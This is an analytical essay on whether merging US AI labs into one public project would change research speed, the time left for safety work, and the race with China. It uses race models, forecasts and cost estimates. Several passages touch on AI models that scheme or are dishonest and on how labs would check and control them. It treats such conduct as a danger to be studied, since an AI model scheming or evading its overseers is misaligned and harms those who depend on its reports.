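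Middling management could cancel a merged lab's gain from pooling if labs vary enough in how much progress they get from each chip, but no one has measured this variation well. As a rough calculation, suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5. The best of five labs would then typically get 1.6 times as much progress from its chips as a middling lab, and a merged lab with middling management would give up about four of the 11 months it gained from pooling. If one standard deviation were a factor of three, the best lab would get 3.6 times as much, and the whole gain would disappear.

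The loss would be smaller if the government closed every lab except the best-run one and gave that lab the others' chips. Its managers and methods would survive, and it could hire selectively from the closed companies. This form of consolidation is probably the fastest if officials choose the right lab, but they might choose the one with the best political connections.

### The fusion and Manhattan Project examples

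The AI safety researcher John Wentworth told Davidson and Hadshar that they had missed the most important consideration, which was that centralization "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress". Another reader asked whether centralization had slowed the US nuclear program. Wentworth answered that the Manhattan Project had clearly sped up work on the bomb, but only because almost nobody in the West had been working on one before. He argued that the project showed the effect of starting work rather than merging existing efforts.

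This is a good reason not to expect the same acceleration in AI, where private companies already spend more than the Manhattan Project did, though Wentworth overstated it, since Britain had a small bomb program by 1941. The Manhattan Project is more useful as evidence that a central project can pursue several approaches at once if its leaders want to. It tried several methods of enriching uranium in parallel and developed two bomb designs.

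Wentworth's own example was nuclear fusion, where many groups in the 1960s were trying different reactor designs and learning quickly. Then, in his account, supporters of the tokamak (a ring-shaped magnetic chamber) argued that it would work if someone built it large enough. They won most government funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Wentworth suspects that there are much better designs that don't need to be as large, and that nobody found them because the money had gone to tokamaks.

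A critic in the thread replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets, electronics and manufacturing. On this view, fusion centralized because it was hard, and startups can now raise money because the missing parts have arrived. A third participant found the timing suspicious because those advances came over several decades, yet the startups appeared together. This participant estimated that about half of the startups use designs other than the tokamak, many dating from the 1960s, and argued that researchers could have tried newer superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s and learned something even if the reactors failed. The critic answered that the advances build on each other and that many depended on better computers.

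Neither side can show what a more varied fusion program would have achieved, so the example doesn't establish that centralization caused the delay. But it illustrates how centralization could plausibly slow progress, when one group wins all the funding and stops paying for alternatives. The risk is lower for AI than it was for fusion, because making AI models larger has kept improving them for years, whereas supporters of large tokamaks were relying on a machine nobody had built. The leading AI companies also already use broadly similar methods, so merging five of them removes fewer than five independent approaches. The risk is greater if further progress requires a new method, which a single lab committed to scaling might never fund.

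### The likely effect and when it would arrive

The effect of a merger on speed depends largely on whether research is limited by compute or by people and time. Suppose merging the five labs takes a year, with no progress during that time, and the combined lab then has 3.5 times the leading lab's research compute. If progress depended only on the total compute spent on research, the combined lab would need a little over two months to catch up to where the leading lab would have been without the merger, because it could run the missed experiments quickly. If progress depended only on researchers' working time, the combined lab would remain a year behind and the extra chips would not help.

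A merged lab would most likely be slower at first and faster later. Ordinary management would reduce the 11-month gain from pooling to about seven months. Limits on people and time would reduce it further, and a disruptive merger could remove several more months. Over two or three years, a competent merger would probably put the lab a few months ahead of where the best company would have been, and perhaps close to a year ahead if the lab also dropped its products. A badly run merger could easily leave the lab behind. Premise 2 is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a speedup of several years.

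AI research agents could make consolidation more likely to speed up research. As agents take over more of the work, a lab's progress depends less on how many researchers stayed after the merger and more on how many agents it can run. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Pooling would give a single lab several companies' share of the capacity to run agents when it was most useful for research.

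A merger begun in December 2026 might not be ready before AI reaches the critical threshold. The government would first need legal authority and a budget, and the owners would probably sue. Emergency powers could put officials in charge within weeks, but combining the staff and their research programs would probably take at least a year. If the threshold comes in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, the labs would reach it during the reorganization, when consolidation is most likely to slow them down. Moving chips to one existing lab would be much quicker, since the government could reassign leases without merging any staff. If the threshold is three or more years away, even a full merger would have time to recover from its early losses.

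## How faster progress can shorten or lengthen the time for safety work

If merging the labs speeds up research, it brings the critical threshold closer. Premise 3, that this leaves less time to make AI safe, does not necessarily follow, because that time also depends on the lab's lead when it reaches the threshold and on how long it then takes to reach superhuman AI.

### How early speed can buy a later pause

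*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* uses two diagrams to illustrate how pooling compute could widen the American lead over China and allow a longer pause. A larger lead also gives a country less reason to hurry.

According to Davidson and Hadshar, a bigger lead reduces racing most reliably if the winner takes everything, both governments act rationally, and each knows how far ahead or behind it is. They don't predict that a merger would widen the lead, because they expect China to speed up too.

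One reader objected that their post compared how tempting a central project and several companies would be to thieves on the same date. By then the central project would have more capable models, and most of the dangers depend on what a model can do, not on when someone builds it. The reader suggested comparing the two arrangements at the same level of capability, and counting the central project's earlier arrival at that level as a separate drawback.

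This suggestion also helps with the dispute about speed. On January 1, 2029, for example, a fast public lab might have an AI that can replace the best researchers, while the companies it replaced would still have been months away from one. The lab looks more dangerous on that date, but the companies would have built the same system by the summer. It is more useful to compare what the lab does once it has the system with what the companies would have done once they had it. The months of preparation lost by building the system early then count against the lab.

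Davidson and Hadshar doubted that China would respond to a single US project as it would to private companies with equally capable models, though they conceded that their reasoning was probably confused somewhere. If the US government put all its resources into one project, Chinese leaders might conclude that AGI mattered more than anything else, and then race harder and try harder to steal the weights. The comparison should therefore also account for China's response.

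### An illustrative model

A small model makes the argument easier to check. All its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose that without a merger the leading US company would reach the threshold in month 20. The next US company would get there D months later, and the nearest foreign rival F months later. The leader can therefore pause for at most D months before a domestic competitor catches up. Now suppose that a merger speeds up the American effort by a months and the foreign one by b months. The public lab has no domestic competitor, so its lead is the gap between it and the foreign rival:

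lead = F + a − b

If the lab spends a share f of its lead on safety work, it pauses for f(F + a − b) months, compared with D months for the company. But it also loses a months of preparation before the threshold. If a month after the threshold is worth v₁ and a month before it is worth v₀, the net gain from merging is:

v₁·[f(F + a − b) − D] − v₀·a

The part with v₁ compares the public lab with the company at equal capability. The part with v₀ is the cost of arriving early.

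In this example, D = 2, F = 8, a = 6 and b = 2, and a month after the threshold is worth twice as much as a month before it (v₁ = 2, v₀ = 1). Pooling and an end to product work might give a six-month speedup. The public lab then reaches the threshold in month 14 and the foreign rival in month 26, which gives the lab a 12-month lead. The company would have reached the threshold in month 20 and paused until month 22.

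| Share of the lead spent (f) | Length of pause, in months | Month in which work resumes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 26 | +14 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 23 | +8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 20 | +2 |
| 5/12 | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 17 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 14 | −10 |

If the lab uses its whole lead to pause, it resumes work four months later than the company would have, regardless of its own speedup. It reaches the threshold in month 20 − a and pauses for F + a − b months, so it resumes in month 20 + F − b, which doesn't depend on a. A lab that gained ten months instead of six would reach the threshold in month 10, pause for 16 months and still resume in month 26. As long as the remaining work takes equally long in every case, the lab's speedup doesn't bring superhuman AI any closer, but each month the rival gains brings it a month closer. If b were five instead of two, the lab would have to resume in month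 23.

This is a good answer to the critics, but it fully works only for a lab that spends its whole lead. Any other lab resumes 1 − f months earlier for each extra month of lead. The critics are right about a lab that spends a quarter of its lead, because it resumes in month 17, five months before the company would have.

In the row where the lab spends half its lead, it resumes in month 20, two months before the company, so there is less total time before superhuman AI. Merging still comes out slightly ahead because the lab loses six months before the threshold but gains four after it, and the later months count double. Premise 3 can therefore be true of calendar time without settling whether the lab has less useful time.

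The model also separates the effect of speed from the effect of merging. Each extra month of speed subtracts v₀ and adds f·v₁, so with these values speed helps only if the lab uses more than half its lead. Merging helps even without a speedup because it removes the domestic competitor that would have caught up after two months. If a were zero and b still two, the lab could pause for up to six months, and using the whole lead would give a net gain of +8. Going faster therefore accounts for only six of the 14 points in the table.

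A merger might also slow the lab down, as John Wentworth expected, which would make *a* negative. If the lab lost four months, it would reach the threshold in month 24, only two months before the foreign rival. The net gain would be +4 if it spent that whole lead and +1 if it spent a quarter. A government that is unlikely to pause would therefore do less harm with a slow lab than with a fast one. Davidson and Hadshar found it reasonable to count slower progress in favor of centralizing, but they told Wentworth that they disliked bureaucracy that delays everything indiscriminately and makes a project less competent. Months gained that way would probably be worth less than months a lab chose to spend on safety work.

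The results depend just as much on what the companies would do. The formula uses the generous assumption that the leading company would spend its entire two-month lead. If it spent none of it, the public lab would break even by spending a quarter of its own lead instead of 5/12. If the companies could agree to pause together until the foreign rival caught up, they would have eight months rather than two. The public lab would then have to spend 11/12 of its lead to match them, and spending all of it would gain only two points.

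### Whether later months are worth more

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one month after the threshold is worth two months before it. If months before and after the threshold were worth the same, the lab in the example would have to spend two-thirds of its lead to break even. If a later month were worth four earlier ones, it would have to spend only 29%. If a later month were worth less than 0.6 of an earlier one, the lab would come out behind even if it paused for the full 12 months after the threshold.

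One reason to prefer later months for safety work is that researchers will be able to study the dangerous systems directly. In the discussion of the 2024 post, Davidson and Hadshar's side argued that there was almost no evidence at the time on whether AI would seek power or scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative) by default. Once researchers have a model that does either, they can test it under different conditions to learn what causes the behavior. Work on weaker models can help them prepare, but some of the findings may not apply to the dangerous systems.

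Researchers can also use stronger models for safety research. The commenter who compared AGI projects to draws from an urn wanted a tightly controlled process that uses any trustworthy system for safety research before anyone builds the next one. Past the threshold, a lab could run many copies of its AI researchers, and a month of safety work might then produce as much research as a year does now. In that case, a ratio of two is far too low.

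However, AI models may be least helpful where safety research most needs help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made the fastest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to train a model to choose a good research direction, and safety research often has to work out what to measure, whereas much of capability research already has a score to improve.

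These models predate the threshold, and an AI that could really replace the best researchers could presumably design a decent evaluation. But a lab might get most of the way to the threshold through progress on tasks with checkable answers. Its AI would then speed up capability research much more than safety research for some months, and pausing during those months would be less useful than the label "after the threshold" suggests.

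A lab also loses much of the speed its AI researchers offer if it can't tell whether they are honest, because it has to check their work by other means. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that companies were not on track to align an AI of this kind, meaning to give it the aims its developers intend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the industry should pause or substantially pace development now, before such a system exists. The months after the threshold are dangerous too, because someone could steal or misuse the system.

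The case for having more time before the threshold rests mostly on work that AI can't speed up much. Legislatures have to pass laws, regulators have to hire people, and governments have to negotiate ways to verify each other's promises. Basic research can also depend on experiments and discussions that take years. But legislatures can also use the time provided by a pause after the threshold. In the example where the lab spends its whole lead on a pause, lawmakers have six months less before the threshold but four months more before superhuman AI. The lost six months matter for anything that has to be ready at the threshold, such as protection against theft and rules about who may give the system orders. For a treaty that only has to be in place before superhuman AI, the fast lab that pauses is better.

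A lab also does not have to take its whole pause after the threshold. If months before the threshold turn out to be worth more, a lab with a 12-month lead could stop just short of it and spend most of the lead there. The argument for speed would then hold even at ratios below 0.6, provided the lab knew how close the threshold was.

A very fast merger could also undermine the advantage it was supposed to create, because the value of later months depends on what the lab did in earlier ones. A lab that arrives with good security and tested ways of catching a dishonest model can begin using its AI researchers at once, while an unprepared lab must spend the start of its pause on that work. If arriving six months early reduced v₁ from two to one, the gain for a lab that spent its whole lead would fall from +14 to +4. Later months are probably worth more for technical research, perhaps more than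 twice as much, but only for a lab that has done this groundwork.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the last stretch, from the threshold to superhuman AI, takes everyone the same amount of time. A public lab with pooled compute might cover it faster. Suppose it takes 12 months of work for a company or the foreign rival, but eight for the public lab. If the lab only wants to finish no later than the rival, it can still wait until month 38 to finish, four months after the company would have, so the added speed does no harm. But a lab that pauses for only three months would finish in month 25, nine months before the company instead of the five implied by the table, so the added speed would leave less time for safety work.

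A pause also requires a point at which to stop. One reader of the post doubted that human-level and superhuman AI differ much, because an AI that could think as robustly as a person would already far exceed people in other ways. On that view, the number of projects hardly matters; only the quality of the first one to get there does. The lab might learn that it had crossed the threshold only after its AI had done months of research. Another reader thought a central project could more easily stop to investigate early warning signs, such as hints of scheming. It would then take several short pauses before the threshold, and the effect of merging on the timetable would be unclear.

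The foreign rival will still be there when the pause ends, and the commenter with the urn argued that building a safe system three months before someone else builds an unsafe one does little good. The formula counts a month of safety work at the leading lab as a gain for everyone, which is true only if the lab shares its methods, the rival adopts them, or the safe system can protect people from the unsafe one. If a 12-month pause produced excellent research but the lab kept it secret and the rival went ahead without it, the pause would be worth much less than 24 points.

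Theft could shorten the lead at any moment. The Forethought note therefore treats security as an addition to the lead, since a country has to discount its lead by the chance that a rival will steal the weights. If a thief copied the system on the day it crossed the threshold, the public lab's 12 months would shrink to however long the rival needed to put the copy to use. The lab would lose the six months it gained by moving fast, but the disadvantage of arriving early would remain.

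The formula also gives every month of a pause equal weight, although researchers would probably do the most useful work first. If the first six months after the threshold were worth two points each and the rest one point each, the gain from spending the whole lead would be +8 instead of +14. The quantities also depend on one another. A larger American speedup may provoke a larger foreign one, and the share of its lead that a lab spends may depend on how long the lead is.

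### How soon the threshold may come

This matters more if little time remains. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a six-month speedup amounts to about one and two-thirds doublings, so models could complete tasks about three times as long. If the trend continued from 27 hours, models would reach month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) by September 2027 and year-long ones (about 2,000 hours) by the fall of 2028.

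It is much harder to say which of these lengths, if any, corresponds to the critical threshold. The AI Futures Project's August forecast revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), points out that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company replace its software engineers, or whether any finite one would. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Current models are far past that easy range, so this distortion matters less for the next few doublings, but there may be others among longer tasks.

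AI also looks less capable on work inside the companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff give to AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a lag of a year and a half at METR's rate. The lag could be longer, since Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

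The most alarming recent evidence concerns the speed of research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to the company's data, estimated that capabilities there were growing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI.) The article also notes that the change is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations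 were very uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. It estimates when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI. That is very close to the critical threshold. All six authors of the November update now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that superhuman AI will arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, with these results:

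| Method | Predicted arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of recent progress in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extension of how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extension of Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the growing research speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
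| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates would be more reassuring if the methods did not share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report, and an error in those sources would shift most of the dates together. The forecasts have also been unstable. The group's best-known work, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November, the group calculated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the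 scenario. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then.

An early threshold doesn't have to mean an equally early arrival of superhuman AI. METR's findings strongly persuaded Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately that progress would then keep accelerating. More capable AI does more research, which improves AI further, but this loop speeds up only if extra research labor is still useful without more chips. Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would have prevented any large speedup. A shortage could still appear later, and Davidson considers sustained acceleration far from inevitable.

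His distinction also affects the value of pooling. If chips become the limit after the threshold, the last stretch takes longer for everyone, and a lab with several companies' chips gets through it much faster than the others. If chips don't become the limit, the last stretch may take only months, and a deliberate pause could provide most of the time for safety work.

If the threshold came in 2027, a merger begun now would still be in its disruptive early stage, so a would be close to zero or negative. The critics' worry would then be mostly irrelevant, as would the argument that speed creates a lead. Merging could still help by removing domestic competitors, and its value would depend on how far behind the foreign rival was and how much of that gap the lab would use for safety work. If the threshold were several years away, a could be positive, but losing six months out of five years would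 do less harm than losing six months out of 12, because the most urgent preparations could still come first.

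## Whether a consolidated lab would be free of rivals

Consolidation removes a lab's domestic competitors by definition. Premise 4, that no rival would be close enough to force the public lab to move faster, therefore depends on how close foreign developers are.

### Why rivals force the pace

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

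A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is low, a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. It depends on what the teams know:

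- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, and all are equally likely to win.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weaker teams take more risks, but the most capable team still wins.
- If everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins with *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its margin over the second team.

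The table uses their formulas to show how the chance of disaster changes when five teams become two.

| What teams know | μ = 1, *e* = 1 | μ = 4, *e* = 1 | μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% → 50% | 20% → 0% | 60% → 0% |
| Their own capability | 83% → 67% | 33% → 8% | 72% → 56% |
| Every team's capability | 83% → 67% | 45% → 23% | 67% → 42% |

Having fewer teams reduces risk in all of these cases, but a single team would have no reason to skimp on safety. In the first column, going from five teams to two cuts risk by 17 to 30 percentage points, and going from two to one would remove the remaining 50 to 67. A national merger that leaves one foreign competitor achieves only the smaller reduction.

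Having fewer teams can even raise the risk slightly. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, a larger field makes it more likely that a strong, careful team wins. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from five teams to two raises the risk from 0.5% to 2%. The risk is also never lower than when teams know nothing, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners.

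The version with full information fits a merger best, because a merged lab's capability is not another random draw. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, a Chinese lab has 0.6, and *e* is 1. The leading company chooses a safety level of 0.05. If the two companies merge without gaining any capability, the margin and the safety level both rise sixfold to 0.3, but a disaster is still 70% likely.

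But a merger might also increase enmity (*e*). With full information, five teams at *e* = 0.5 face the same 67% risk as two teams at *e* = 1. If consolidation turned a commercial contest into one between two governments, the added enmity could cancel the entire benefit of having fewer teams.

Other work suggests that the remaining team's behavior matters too. In a later race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), larger groups are dangerous because they are more likely to include a team that ignores safety and wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human participants, suggests that the team in second place is the one more likely to neglect safety. After a successful American merger that team would probably be Chinese, and its carelessness would matter most if the American lab waited long enough for it to catch up.

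### Who would remain

China has the most developers outside the United States. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chains, used a broad count of 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organizations made 79 of them, American organizations made 68, and organizations elsewhere made 17.

Cost keeps most other countries away from the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, but also reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If a public lab paused for a year, the computing power needed to match it would fall by almost two-thirds, even without cheaper chips. A long pause could therefore bring in competitors that were far behind the lab when the pause began.

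Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, pose a different problem, because no government can recall them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024 and were still ahead in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of 2026. Most people who download such a model can't train a better one, but the weights give a well-funded newcomer a starting point only a few months behind the frontier.

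*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that teams within a merged project could race each other. Their director could at least order them to stop, which nobody can do to a lab in another country.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's independent capability index converts test scores into time. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

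The gap looks much smaller in several reports. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures compare test scores, so they can be consistent with a lag of many months. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only about a fifth as long.

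The gap is also wider on some difficult tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, impressed many people with its general performance. British and American government testers then had it attempt a simulated attack on a company network, as described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

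All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their actual lead may be longer. But Chinese labs might be holding back models too.

Anthropic thinks the American lead over Chinese labs could grow. In May 2026, its paper *2028* (2026) described the lead as "at least several months" and argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese labs from distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). The paper's main evidence is about computing power, including an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

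Anthropic competes with these labs and would benefit from the policies it recommends. China's shortage of chips has not yet produced a lasting gap of that size. The average gap is seven months, well below 12. The trend is also disputed. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described China as closing the gap. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

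Anthropic's policies don't require a merger, but they would make a merger more useful, because no company can use a long lead over China to slow down while a domestic competitor is close behind. If a public lab dropped its products, distillation would also become much harder, because competitors could no longer buy access to its best models. To that extent, premise 1 supports premise 4.

On current evidence, a merged American lab would start with a foreign rival roughly four to nine months behind. That is probably a bigger lead than any American company has today, but it is too small to call the lab free of rivals.

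### How China might respond

The gap could shrink if China responded by merging its own labs, which according to the Forethought note it might do more efficiently than the United States. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. But according to the note, China could lack the chips to keep up, in which case consolidation would widen the gap.

A shortage of chips would not stop China from gaining months by merging its labs. The gain depends on how divided the chips were beforehand and how fast each lab's supply was growing. If four equal labs merge, the new lab has four times the compute of any one of them, however few chips they have. That equals one year of growth for American labs whose compute quadruples each year, and two years for Chinese labs whose compute only doubles. Limits on people and time would reduce both gains, but there is no reason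 to assume that the American one would be larger.

It is less clear that China is racing toward superintelligence now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that it doesn't yet appear to be. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they suspect that American companies and officials have done most to spread the idea that China is racing. Anthropic cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. Both could be right, since a government can subsidize an industry without aiming for superintelligence. If Rendall and colleagues are right, however, an American national project could prompt China to start racing.

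The labs that Beijing would speed up also show less evidence of safety work. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a CAISI test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Theft is the cheapest way for China to catch up. The Forethought note points out that larger organizations are more vulnerable in some ways, such as having more employees a spy could recruit. It concludes that consolidation would do more to stop ordinary thieves than China, which is unusually capable and would be trying harder. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union.

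However, stealing the weights would not give China the chips to run them. Anthropic cites an estimate that, under stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries used the same AI model to do research, the American lab could run about 11 times as many copies, so China would still be behind in research after catching up in models.

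### The Manhattan Trap

The size of a lead can also make it dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. A country needs to win the race only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even another country's nuclear deterrent. The argument for racing also assumes that governments are rational and understand this, so a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival.

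This creates a dilemma for the leading country. If spying works, the rival can keep up, and if it fails, the rival has a reason to attack the data centers before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out. The rival might not realize what is at stake, but then there would have been no race. The leader might hide its progress, but a project this large uses too much power and equipment to stay secret. Or the rival might hold off on attacking because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

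The third case is the most awkward for supporters of consolidation, because the same long lead that would let the lab slow down would give a frightened rival a reason to attack. Merging the labs might also make an attack easier if it put their work in fewer places.

Katzke and Futerman add that a system stronger than every army would probably come from very rapid progress, when it would be hardest to control. Even if its developers kept control, a handful of people could overpower their own country's institutions. Both countries would therefore prefer that neither build it. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there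 is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

That conclusion depends on the payoff for racing while the other side holds back. If it were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. A government might well believe the payoff was that high if it thought it could control the system and trusted itself with the power. Katzke and Futerman also concede that fear of the rival can outweigh fear of the technology. In another of their examples, a government sees a 10% risk of losing control of the system but builds it anyway, because it sees a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise.

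A second reply is that an attack is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues observe that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. They find war easier to imagine if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, which is when a public lab would most want to pause.

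Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead and "cash in" part of it for safety work. With that lead, the United States could negotiate an international safety regime. According to Rendall and colleagues, this plan assumes that China would not attack first and would then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation that caused an acceptable level of harm.

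The trap applies to private labs too. If a private company came close to superintelligence, China would have much the same reason to steal from it or attack it. The argument counts against consolidation only to the extent that a government lab would look more threatening, get further ahead or be easier to attack. All three might well be true, but nobody knows how much difference that would make to China.

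### Whether a safety mission would reassure rivals

Supporters can answer that much of this hostility is a response to projects meant to win the race, and that a lab founded to make AI safe might alarm China less. There is little direct evidence either way, and theory gives both sides some support. In the race model, lower enmity reduces risk unless the risk is already zero. But the states in *The Manhattan Trap* care about their survival, so they would judge the lab by what it could do to them. A government can also change a lab's mission much faster than a rival can build its own lab.

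Anthropic, for example, says its mission is to help humanity get through the arrival of very powerful AI safely. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman cite this as a reason for China to worry. Officials in Beijing would read both statements, and they would also hear what the president says. A public lab would answer to the president, who in 2026 was declaring that whoever wins AI wins.

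Actions that a rival can check would probably reassure it more than a mission statement. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A public lab could also keep its training chips apart from those that run military systems, so that inspectors could visit without seeing military secrets. Such measures might persuade China that the lab was not preparing an attack, but China would still have to trust whoever controlled the finished system.

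### An international project

Giving other countries a share of that control would come closest to making premise 4 true. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a detailed plan modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that ran communications satellites. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

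The plan is meant to make theft and racing less attractive. Countries that stayed outside but behaved well would receive some of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty. Countries that trained large models without permission or launched cyberattacks would lose all AI-related trade. Founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights and could shut down the data centers.

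Membership is the hardest problem. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15%, while China could join only later, as a minor member. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so the founders' combined 67% would let them outvote China on everything, including when to deploy a model. If China refused to join on those terms, the project would still face its most important rival. More generous terms might bring China in but keep the United States out. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept less influence than the plan gives it.

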